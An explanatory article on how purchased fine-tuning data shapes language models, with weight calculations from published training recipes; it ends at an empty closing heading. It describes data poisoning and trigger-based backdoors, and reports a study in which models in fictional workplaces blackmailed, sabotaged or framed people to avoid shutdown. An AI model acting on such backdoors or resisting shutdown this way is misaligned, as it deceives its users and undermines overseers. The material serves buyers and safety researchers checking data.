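# Small purchased fine-tuning datasets: how strongly they shape an AI model, and which ones a buyer should check first

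## What AI developers buy and where it enters training

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from text and other examples that a developer collects, generates or buys. Most of the text comes from the public web. Publishers license their archives, staffing companies sell their contractors' answers and ratings, and newer startups build practice tasks. Mercor, one of the larger suppliers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026). Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026).

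A developer with many suppliers cannot read everything it receives. Four reviewers might face thirty deliveries in a quarter, including a newspaper archive, a batch of medical answers and a large file of ratings. They could start with the small sets meant for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a chosen dataset), because each example there supposedly changes the model's behaviour far more than a page of web text does. To judge whether they should, a buyer has to know what the purchases consist of and when each one enters training.

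### The training stages and what developers buy for them

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives general text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently respond to questions with answers.

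Developers mostly use licensed text in pretraining. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a training-data summary required by EU law, mentions partnerships that give the company access to non-public archives. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists commercially licensed text and images, along with physical texts that the company acquired. An invented example of licensed text is a 1998 trade-magazine article on repairing steel bridges. Nothing in it is marked as a question or an answer, and it is one of millions of documents in the training data.

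Mid-training is a shorter stage that repeats the same prediction exercise on selected, higher-quality text. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mid-training comes directly after pretraining and before a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents. For this stage, a developer might buy textbook problems with every step of the solution written out, such as one on the loads in a bridge truss.

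Everything after that is post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. Other developers arrange post-training differently. For example, NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Nano describes supervised fine-tuning followed by a single reinforcement learning stage that also uses human preferences.

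In supervised fine-tuning, the model is given a request and a good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. For a request *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the software usually minimises −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁). The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that the request normally doesn't count towards the sum and the text now shows how the assistant should behave. Buyers acquire roughly three kinds of material for supervised fine-tuning.

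Instruction data pairs an ordinary request with a good response. For example, a contractor might supply a page of meeting notes, a request to turn them into a task list, and the finished list with a person's name next to each task.

Safety data shows when and how the model should refuse, warn or act with restraint. In an invented example, a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed some painkillers, and the sample answer first urges the parent to call the emergency services immediately. A writer who thinks safety data consists only of refusals would get this item wrong. People from outside the developer do some of this sort of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes how the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad answers).

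Expert data costs more per item because paid specialists write it. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on such workers, follows a former content marketer through a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers called the customer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. In a hypothetical item, a tax lawyer might ask where a freelancer who moves from Lisbon to Berlin in June must file a return, then add an answer and a criterion such as "asks where the person kept a permanent home".

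Developers buy only some of this data. OpenAI says its own and third-party models may generate examples for purposes that include instruction following and safety, so human-written items from a supplier can end up in the same training mixture as machine-written ones.

To produce preference data, a rater compares two or more answers to the same request and picks the best one. The developer can train a separate scoring model on many such choices and use its scores to guide the assistant's training, or train the assistant directly to make the chosen answers more likely. For example, two answers might explain why a loaf of bread failed to rise, and the rater might prefer the shorter one, which asks how old the yeast is. The delivered record may contain little more than the two answers and the choice, and a wrong choice won't make either answer look odd.

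A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task with a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in this trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, list its parts as a set of actions the model can take, a context such as a file system or a simulated website, a prompt that sets the objective, and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be an automatic test or another language model working from written criteria. In one common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and training makes it more likely to do what the higher-scoring attempts did. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. Suppliers build copies of business software for this purpose, and Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* gives Salesforce and Excel as examples. In an invented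 example, the model might be given forty receipts in a copy of an expenses program and told to file only the travel costs, and the grader would compare the filed total with the correct one.

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a single task costs $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a company in the same business, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per task during training. By these figures, a buyer typically spends more on training with a task than on buying it, which is one reason to care whether the grader works.

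The type of data purchased does not always determine the training stage where it is used. Developers can use an expert's written criteria for grading in reinforcement learning and the expert's answer for supervised fine-tuning. Barber and Denain report that developers also use successful attempts at practice tasks as mid-training text. NVIDIA built a further dataset from a set of HackerRank coding problems, with solutions generated by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A mistake in a purchased problem could therefore reappear under another dataset's name, and a buyer who lists only original deliveries would lose track of it.

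Outsiders who want to judge a buyer's work see very little of this. The EU summaries follow a template whose stated goal, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), is transparency about training data. In August 2026, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) graded most of the summaries it found C for transparency, and lower still for usefulness. NVIDIA discloses more than most. Its summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models names tool-use data from Mercor, a mathematics pack from Turing and dialogue data from Patronus. NVIDIA lists these under private third-party datasets, while OpenAI describes vendor-made data under "other sources", which makes even a simple comparison awkward. The template also has no field for the training stage at which a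 dataset is used.

California's law AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they purchased or licensed their datasets, according to the law firm FKKS. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in their first disclosures, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), so anyone ranking purchases by risk will need the developer's internal records.

### Deliberate tampering and ordinary bad work

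Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change how the trained model behaves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, lists several possible aims: to influence the model's output, to make it worse at certain tasks, or to embed a backdoor. Poisoning can also help an attacker steal training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 50 poisoned samples more than tripled the rate at which two models reproduced other contributors' training instructions nearly word for word.

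A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a customer-service model might handle refunds correctly except when a message contains a certain order code, in which case it approves everything. Ordinary testing would miss this unless a tester happened to use the code. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also used long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another as triggers, and it treats a trigger as a pattern of conditions rather than a fixed phrase. Searching a purchased dataset for strange strings therefore checks for only one type of trigger.

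Researchers usually report the strength of a backdoor as an attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. If testers send the refund model 200 messages that contain the code and deserve no refund, and it approves 150, the rate is 75%. Testers also need to measure how often the model wrongly approves similar messages without the code. If it approves 60% of those, the model is bad at refunds in general, and the trigger has raised the rate by only 15 percentage points.

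Fine-tuning can cause harm without any trigger. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" to mean a broad departure from a model's original safety behaviour after further training, whether the model then refuses too little or too much. In some of their tests, entirely benign fine-tuning samples weakened a model's safety training. So a bad result after fine-tuning does not prove that anyone tampered with the data, or even that the data contained errors.

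Careless work is probably the more familiar problem for a buyer. A contractor may misread the guidelines, a doctor may rely on an outdated dosage, or a rater may click through the last fifty comparisons without reading them. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors are not just using language models to do the work. Machine-written data can also be faulty. When NVIDIA audited examples that other models had generated for Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that some aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it removed them with keyword and pattern filters. The company does not suggest that anyone planted them.

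Training software adjusts the parameters in the same way whether an error is careless or deliberate, but the difference matters a good deal for checking. Careless errors are usually not hidden, and a competent reviewer who opens the right item has a fair chance of seeing them. Someone who tampers on purpose can write items that each satisfy the guidelines, and can keep their number low. Li and colleagues note that most attack research assumes someone who can insert training samples but has no direct access to the model's parameters. A supplier's contractor is in roughly that position.

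### The claim in three parts

The usual argument for examining purchased fine-tuning datasets first is that they are tiny but powerful. Its claims are better assessed separately, because they need different evidence and one can be false while the others are true.

- **Size:** purchased fine-tuning sets are small beside the text used in pretraining. A count of documents or tokens settles this.
- **Weight:** developers give these sets a large share of training relative to their size, for example by repeating them or by using them in a late stage with little else in the mixture. The evidence is in the training recipe.
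- **Influence:** one fine-tuning example changes the model's behaviour more than one pretraining document does. Only experiments can show this, ideally ones that train the same model with and without the examples in question.

A small dataset does not necessarily carry much weight in training, since a developer could use a small expert set once, in mid-training, and never again. Even heavily weighted data may have little influence, because a model that already answers in the desired way has little to learn from a thousand more examples, however often the software repeats them. Any claim that some examples have more influence than others also has to refer to a particular behaviour, because a single safety example might have a clear effect on refusals and none on arithmetic.

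This suggests that buyers should check fine-tuning datasets first. One reason is that these datasets can be small enough for people to review in full, which would be true even if the claim about their influence turned out to be wrong. At five minutes an item, one reader would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to go through 10,000 expert answers. A licensed archive of a million articles would take the same reader around forty years.

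But the inference also requires that someone had the opportunity to put bad items into the set and that the planned check can find them. None of the three parts establishes either condition. A small, heavily weighted dataset written by the developer's own staff may deserve less attention than a larger one that passed through several subcontractors. The argument also fits reinforcement learning environments poorly. The buyer may receive only a few hundred tasks, but each grader scores every attempt the model makes, so counting examples like documents would understate how much training depends on each purchased item.

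## Calculating how much weight a purchased dataset carries

A dataset's weight is its share of the training in a given stage. A buyer who can see the training recipe can calculate this share with simple arithmetic before reading any examples.

1. Count the examples, and count separately how many different requests they contain.
2. Count the tokens that enter the loss, the error score that training reduces. In supervised fine-tuning these are usually the answer tokens only.
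3. Multiply by the number of passes the training software makes through the dataset, and by any extra factor the developer applies to its loss.
4. Divide by the same product for everything in the stage.
5. Note the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters), the batch size (how much data goes into one update) and the stages that come afterwards.

A dataset's weight is *n·t·e·w* divided by the sum of *n·t·e·w* over all the datasets in the stage, where *n* is the number of examples, *t* is the number of counted tokens per example, *e* is the number of passes, and *w* is an extra factor that is normally 1. For example, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each come to 10 million tokens over two passes, which gives them a weight of 1% in a stage that totals 1 billion.

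Ranking datasets by tokens rather than examples can completely reorder a buyer's list. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives both counts for an assistant that Amazon researchers built on a public base model. The fine-tuning mixture contains 44.5 billion tokens, but only 27.0 billion enter the loss, because the software ignores system messages, user turns and tool results. The last column below shows tokens per example, calculated from the paper's counts.

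| Category in the Rufus-Air mixture | Share of examples | Share of counted tokens | Counted tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | 39.6% | 14.2% | about 1,080 |
| General chat | 17.7% | 12.2% | about 2,060 |
| Science and engineering | 15.1% | 8.8% | about 1,740 |
| Maths | 12.7% | 29.4% | about 6,950 |
| Code | 8.8% | 15.7% | about 5,360 |
| Coding agent | 6.1% | 19.7% | about 9,690 |

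A buyer who ranked these by number of examples would check general agent tasks first and coding-agent recordings last, although each recording has about nine times as many counted tokens. Token share is the right measure here because the software averages the loss over tokens. Some training software averages within each answer first, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. In that case, the share of examples is the better guide. The buyer has to ask which method the developer uses.

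For preference data, a buyer should use a different unit and count pairs of answers. The standard form of direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on such data, computes one loss value per pair.

### Olmo 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute has published the data for every stage of Olmo 3, so anyone can do the calculation. These figures from *Olmo 3* are for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons at length before answering.

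| Stage | Material | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents | Up to about seven for the best web pages |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents | At most about one |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 examples | Two |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | One |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 tasks | Repeated attempts at each task |

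There are about 1,700 pretraining documents for every fine-tuning example. The gap in tokens is smaller because reasoning answers are long. The team allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer when it had a model regenerate unfinished maths solutions. If every fine-tuning answer were that long, the set would total about 73 billion tokens, or 1.2% of the pretraining text, so the claim about size holds for Olmo 3 by a wide margin.

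A dataset's weight depends on the training stage in which it is used. A licensed archive of 100 million tokens would be 0.0017% of Olmo 3's pretraining text but 0.1% of its mid-training text, a share 59 times larger. The Olmo 3 team thinks a small but valuable source is unlikely to matter in pretraining and is better saved for mid-training. It also keeps question-and-answer data out of pretraining, partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on test results.

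Developers also repeat material they value. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture contains three times as many tokens of source code as the collection the code came from, so the average file appears about three times. For web text, the team scored pages for quality within each topic. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. This kind of scoring could greatly raise or lower a purchased archive's weight, and the contract with the publisher wouldn't show it.

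Fine-tuning sets can repeat the same problems, so the number of examples can overstate the number of different problems. The largest part of the Olmo 3 set has 752,997 maths examples but only about 47,000 different problems, because the team kept the original dataset's 16-fold repetition, in which the same problem appears with different solutions. If one problem is badly worded, the model trains on answers to it 16 times per pass, or 32 times over two passes. A supplier's 1,000 problems may therefore become 16,000 training examples.

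The same material can also enter training at several stages. About 6% of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens are instruction data, and another 8% are worked reasoning. The team then built the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, on top of the fine-tuned reasoning model. That means Instruct was trained on the 2.27 million reasoning examples before its own 2.15 million. A buyer therefore has to calculate a weight for each stage and for each model built on it.

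### A rough step for each example

Weight is a share, so it does not show how far one example moves the model. A buyer can estimate this crudely from the training settings. In the simplest form of training, the software computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. It averages the gradients in a batch of *B* examples and moves the parameters by the learning rate *η* times the average. Over *e* passes, an example with gradient *g* contributes about (*η* × *e* ÷ *B*) × *g*. The part in parentheses is the rough step.

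The estimates below use the highest learning rate in each stage. For Olmo 3, they convert the batch size from tokens to documents of average length. The Rufus-Air row uses 1.6 passes because Chang and colleagues trained for three passes but continued from a version saved partway through the second.

| Item | Learning rate | Passes | Items per batch | Rough step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining document | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | about 2,740 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
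| Olmo 3 mid-training document | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | about 4,950 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Rufus-Air fine-tuning example | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 4,096 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

On this measure the fine-tuning example gets the smallest step, about a fifth of the pretraining document's. The comparison is loose, since Rufus-Air has 106 billion parameters and developers usually choose lower learning rates for larger models. It also depends on when the document appears in pretraining. By the end of Olmo 3's pretraining, the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, and a document there gets about half the step of the Rufus-Air example. Still, the settings alone don't support the idea that each fine-tuning example gets a much larger step. If such examples have far more influence, most of it must come from factors this rough estimate leaves out.

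This calculation mainly leaves out the gradient. When a model predicts the next token, the error signal for the correct token is one minus the probability the model gave it. A token given 99% probability produces a signal of 0.01, and one given 2% produces 0.98. An example of unfamiliar behaviour can therefore change the model much more than one that matches what it already does. Gradients from different examples can also reinforce or cancel each other. Thousands of fine-tuning answers in the same format probably push the model in similar directions, while a web page about bridges and one about bread have less in common.

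Adaptive optimisers complicate the estimate further. Chang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides the update to each parameter by a running measure of the recent size of that parameter's gradients. With their settings, this measure mostly reflects the last 20 or so updates. If all the gradients in a stage were ten times smaller, AdamW would make almost the same updates. An example's effect therefore depends on the examples around it, and a mildly surprising answer can have more effect in a stage where nothing else is surprising. The software also scales down any update whose overall gradient is too large, which limits the effect of a batch full of strange items.

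How to combine the learning rate and batch size is also debatable. *Olmo 3* lists the square of the learning rate divided by the batch size, which is almost the same at the peak of pretraining and of mid-training. The plain ratio of learning rate to batch size, per token, is 38% higher in mid-training. I don't think a buyer should rank two purchases on a difference of that size.

A document's weight also depends on when it appears within a training stage. Olmo 3's learning rate falls linearly to zero during mid-training, so a document in the last hundredth of the stage gets less than 1% of the starting rate. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the low rates across suppliers. But if they add a late delivery at the end, it could have much less effect than its token count suggests.

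Passes through the same data also differ in their effects. During the fine-tuning of Rufus-Air, the loss dropped each time a new pass began, from 0.42 at the end of the first to 0.34 at the end of the third, but scores on questions outside the training data levelled off within the first pass. The model kept getting better at reproducing the training answers without measurably improving on the tests. Multiplying by the number of passes therefore probably overstates how much general skill a repeated set adds, but it is a reasonable warning of how well the model may learn an error in the set.

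### Repeated attempts in reinforcement learning

The weight of a purchased practice task depends on how often the model attempts it, because the task comes with no answer tokens to count and the model writes the text it trains on. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (Wu, He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the carmaker XPeng trained a 20-billion-parameter model, with enough detail to calculate the attempts per task. The tool-use training ran for 512 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task. That makes 524,288 attempts from a pool of about 8,500 tasks, or about 62 attempts per task. The same calculation gives about 61 for instruction following and just over 30 each for code and maths.

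Attempts can also be long, and Olmo 3's averaged 14,628 tokens in reinforcement learning. At that length, 62 attempts at one purchased task would produce over 900,000 tokens of training text. By comparison, the average fine-tuning example in Rufus-Air has 3,000 counted tokens.

This repetition is offset by a much lower learning rate and by each task's small share of an update. Chang and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning, a fiftieth of their fine-tuning peak. In their reasoning stage, one visit to a task supplied 16 of the 2,048 attempts in an update. Multiplying the learning rate by that share gives a step of roughly 8 × 10⁻⁹ per visit, less than half that of a fine-tuning example. Four visits, the number in XPeng's tool-use training, would bring the total to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, slightly more than a fine-tuning example.

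The attempts also push the model in different directions. Olmo 3's training software takes each attempt's score and subtracts the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the successful ones get +0.75 and the other 12 get −0.25, so training makes responses like those 12 less likely. Sixty-two attempts therefore don't have the same effect as 62 copies of one good answer, but the grader still applies its standard of success 62 times.

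Some purchased tasks never reach the model. The coding stage of Rufus-Air had a pool of 29,405 problems. Chang and colleagues ran 23 steps with 128 problems each, then switched to 64 problems per step, and continued from the version saved at step 33. By that step, the software had drawn at most 3,584 problems, or 12% of the pool. A buyer who divided total attempts by total problems would get an average of about eight, but the model made 64 attempts at each problem drawn and none at the rest.

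Difficulty filters make the weights more uneven. In the reasoning stage, the same team sampled 1,024 tasks for every 256 it needed and kept those on which the model sometimes succeeded but averaged no more than 0.8. As the model improved, tasks it had always failed became usable and others dropped out. A buyer can tell only from the training logs which purchased tasks the model learned from. A task's weight can also grow after the purchase. The Allen Institute extended one reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same tasks, which roughly tripled every task's weight, measured in attempts.

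### Loss factors and later stages

Sometimes a developer sets the weight directly. XPeng trained four specialist models and then taught a single model to match their predictions. Someone who saw only the list of datasets for that last stage would have ranked instruction following first, because it supplied the largest share of requests, 16,500 of 51,500 (32%). But the team multiplied the loss for those requests by 0.3 and left the others at 1. If responses in all four areas were equally long, instruction following would fall to about 12% of the weighted total, the smallest share.

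The same stage capped the loss for each token. Tokens above the cap, which were among the most surprising to the model, contributed no direct gradient. This is one reason to ask for the actual loss settings, since they can determine whether an unusual example has a large effect or has its strangest parts ignored.

The order of stages matters because they all change the same parameters. Rufus-Air went through fine-tuning and then seven rounds of reinforcement learning, and Chang and colleagues warn that this order does not protect earlier gains. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the model's score rose from 68.2 after fine-tuning to 73.5 after the reasoning stage. It had fallen to 67.9 after the coding stage, then rose to 71.1 after training on instruction following, and the finished model scored 75.6. Some of this variation is probably measurement noise. But a dataset's weight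 in its own stage clearly does not determine how much of its effect remains at the end, and for planted behaviour the remaining effect has to be measured separately.

Probably the best mechanical argument for the special importance of fine-tuning data is that fewer later updates can overwrite it. This applies more strongly to the final stage than to the first round of fine-tuning. In Rufus-Air, the final stage was reinforcement learning from preferences, which came after all the coding, search and tool-use training.

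### How small a purchased set is today

The idea of a tiny, handmade fine-tuning set comes from an earlier period. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on about 13,000 requests with sample answers. Meta used 27,540 supervised examples for Llama 2 in 2023. A few dozen people could write a set that size, and each would contribute a noticeable part of it.

Current fine-tuning mixtures are hundreds of times larger. Olmo 3 has 2.27 million examples, XPeng's model has 5.27 million, and Rufus-Air has 9.01 million. Rufus-Air's 27 billion counted tokens are less than half a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, but more than a quarter of Olmo 3's mid-training tokens. Calling fine-tuning data "small" is therefore accurate relative to pretraining, but doubtful relative to anything else.

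Other models wrote much of this material. Just over half of XPeng's examples are maths and code data, for which the team used models from Alibaba and DeepSeek as teachers. Chang and colleagues took all their data from 17 public datasets, several of which include answers from models such as DeepSeek-R1, and commissioned no new human annotation. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team built preference data without human raters, taking each preferred answer from a large Qwen model and each rejected answer from a much smaller one. These mixtures show that a capable assistant can be fine-tuned with little or no newly purchased human writing. But none of these teams is a typical customer of the big data suppliers, so we can't infer from their mixtures how much the largest commercial developers buy.

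If a developer bought 10,000 expert answers of 500 tokens each and added them to the Rufus-Air mixture, they would make up 0.1% of the examples and 0.02% of the counted tokens. In Llama 2's supervised set, the same answers would have made up 27% of the examples. To raise them to 5% of the tokens in the Rufus-Air mixture, the developer would have to train on them about 285 times for every pass through the rest. It would be easier to train on them alone in a short final stage, where their weight would be 100%. The supplier delivers the same file in each case and may never learn how the developer used it.

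This weakens the general claim that purchased fine-tuning data carries a heavy weight. Mixed evenly into millions of machine-written examples, it carries very little.

A dataset can make up a small share of a training stage but a large share of its examples on one subject. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set includes 290 examples about the model's identity, about 0.013% of the total. Before training the larger model, the team also removed answers in which a model identified itself as something other than Olmo, which left few examples to contradict those 290 on the model's name. The Instruct version has a set of 69 "hardcoded" examples among more than two million. The developers presumably expected these small sets to have some effect, though including them does not prove they had one.

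A buyer should calculate the purchased dataset's share of everything in the training stage and its share of the examples that bear on the same behaviour. Olmo 3's reasoning set has 89,642 safety examples. A purchase of 5,000 more would be 0.2% of the stage but 5% of the safety data, and if all of them dealt with medical emergencies, they might be most of what the model sees on that subject. The second share takes more work to calculate, because someone has to sort the mixture by subject instead of just counting tokens, but it is more useful for deciding what to read.

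An outsider can't do either division for most commercial models, because a public list of datasets isn't enough without the stages, passes and loss factors. Someone assessing a buyer's work would have to request the counted tokens, passes and loss factor for each purchased set, along with the stage total and the order of stages. If the assessor knew only the size of the delivery, the weight of the 10,000 expert answers above could be anywhere from 0.02% to 100%.

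## What a small dataset changes when its contents are sound

Experiments with good data are a useful first test of influence because they show how much a small dataset can change a model when nobody has made a mistake or tampered with the data.

### LIMA and the idea that fine-tuning selects a style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform tone, and picked 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no preference data or reinforcement learning.

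Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. The team wrote most of the test requests, and it acknowledges that the people who wrote them had been in contact with those who wrote training examples.

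Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If that is right, a small dataset can be enough, because the model only has to learn which of its existing ways of writing to use.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' smaller experiments are closer to a buyer's situation. In ten test conversations, the original LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 sample dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. The training set also included 13 safety examples. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit, and gave advice to a user who hinted at secretly drugging a neighbour's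 barking dog. The team gives no figure for a model trained without the 13 safety examples, so it's unclear how much they contributed to the 80%.

The team also tested how the quality and quantity of training data affected a smaller model, using ChatGPT to rate the helpfulness of its responses on a six-point scale. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality and style, rather than 2,000 unfiltered ones, raised the rating by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as many filtered answers did not raise it further.

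LIMA's examples had an advantage over most purchased ones because they made up the whole training stage. The team also kept versions of the model from between the fifth and tenth pass through the data, and used only 32 examples per batch. By the rough calculation used earlier, each LIMA example got a step at least 14 times as large as an Olmo 3 pretraining document did, and about 80 times as large as a Rufus-Air fine-tuning example did. LIMA is therefore good evidence about the effect of 1,000 examples used alone, but weak evidence about their effect when mixed into nine million.

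### Where more examples kept helping

A model can be rated helpful for its pleasant style even when its answers are wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On a test of school maths, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same questions, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that required combining several facts, though, it usually chose the more accurate copy.

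The same team sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, as the LIMA view predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the set grew to its full 7,500 maths problems. Across several tasks and models, accuracy *P* roughly followed *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), where *D* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor over the range they tested. Two of the three authors worked at Scale AI, and the third did this work while there. The company sells training data, so it has an interest in the conclusion that more data helps.

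In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that quantity mattered for reasoning. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on solved maths problems and tested them on other subjects, including science and planning. With about 15,000 solutions, one per problem, the models did worse than a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems. With about 39,000 correct solutions, they nearly caught up. When the researchers added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, the fine-tuned model matched or beat the reinforcement-learning model.

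A buyer who checked only final answers would have rejected those 98,000 attempts, but Hou and colleagues suggest that many contained sound intermediate steps. They also found that larger sets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that models trained on the larger sets used those methods more often on other subjects. Solutions from a model close to the one in training worked better than those from a stronger model, and the best small set took 70% of its solutions from the close model and 30% from the stronger one. So even when the answers are correct, a buyer can't assume that the most capable source produces the most useful data.

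The original hypothesis still describes part of what happens. Vergara-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score. Pretraining made strong scores possible, and post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach them. Post-training also raised the best scores. One model's best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, though the post-training mixture included training data for that test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that good enough sample answers may give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training altered early layers of the models studied and affected the quality of their judgements,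 which is hard to explain by a change of style alone.

A hundred examples can be enough to change a model's format and tone. A dataset meant to improve reasoning probably needs thousands, and a buyer should measure its effect using questions with checkable answers.

### Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why"

Behaviour under temptation differs from both format and skills like maths. In earlier research, Claude and other models placed in fictional workplaces sometimes did unethical things, such as blackmailing an engineer, to protect a goal or avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Before that training, the model's misbehaviour rate averaged 22% across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

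The researchers traced the problem mainly to a gap in the safety data. Nearly all of it was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own with tools such as email. To fill the gap, they first had Claude generate scenarios built like the tests, and a judge model selected about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though each one showed the right action in a situation very close to the tests.

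The team then gave the model an extra instruction when generating the answers, such as to think carefully about its role and to act openly within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but was more likely to reason about its values. In one transcript made without the instruction, an assistant that assesses boat repairs goes through its goals at length, then takes a sentence or two to rule out sabotaging a rival system. In a transcript made with the instruction, an assistant explains why altering performance data would be falsification, then plans to object openly to the flawed measure behind the dispute. The best set of this kind reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with every set cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so differences in size don't explain the gap.

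The most efficient set was much less like the tests, but three million tokens of it did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In this set, a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. For example, a security architect at a power grid wants to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval. In the sample answer, the AI declines to recommend a number, asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead.

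| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like cases, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Most of the advice set's effect depended on the final rewrite of each answer. Claude drafted and revised each request, then wrote a first answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It then reread the whole exchange beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. When the researchers skipped that rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. Skipping the revision of requests instead gave a rate of 2%, within the margin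 of error.

Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour on the three tests but not in a broader automated audit that used other situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. If a supplier's examples closely resemble the buyer's acceptance test, the model could therefore score very well on it without behaving better in other situations.

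### What this means for someone buying data

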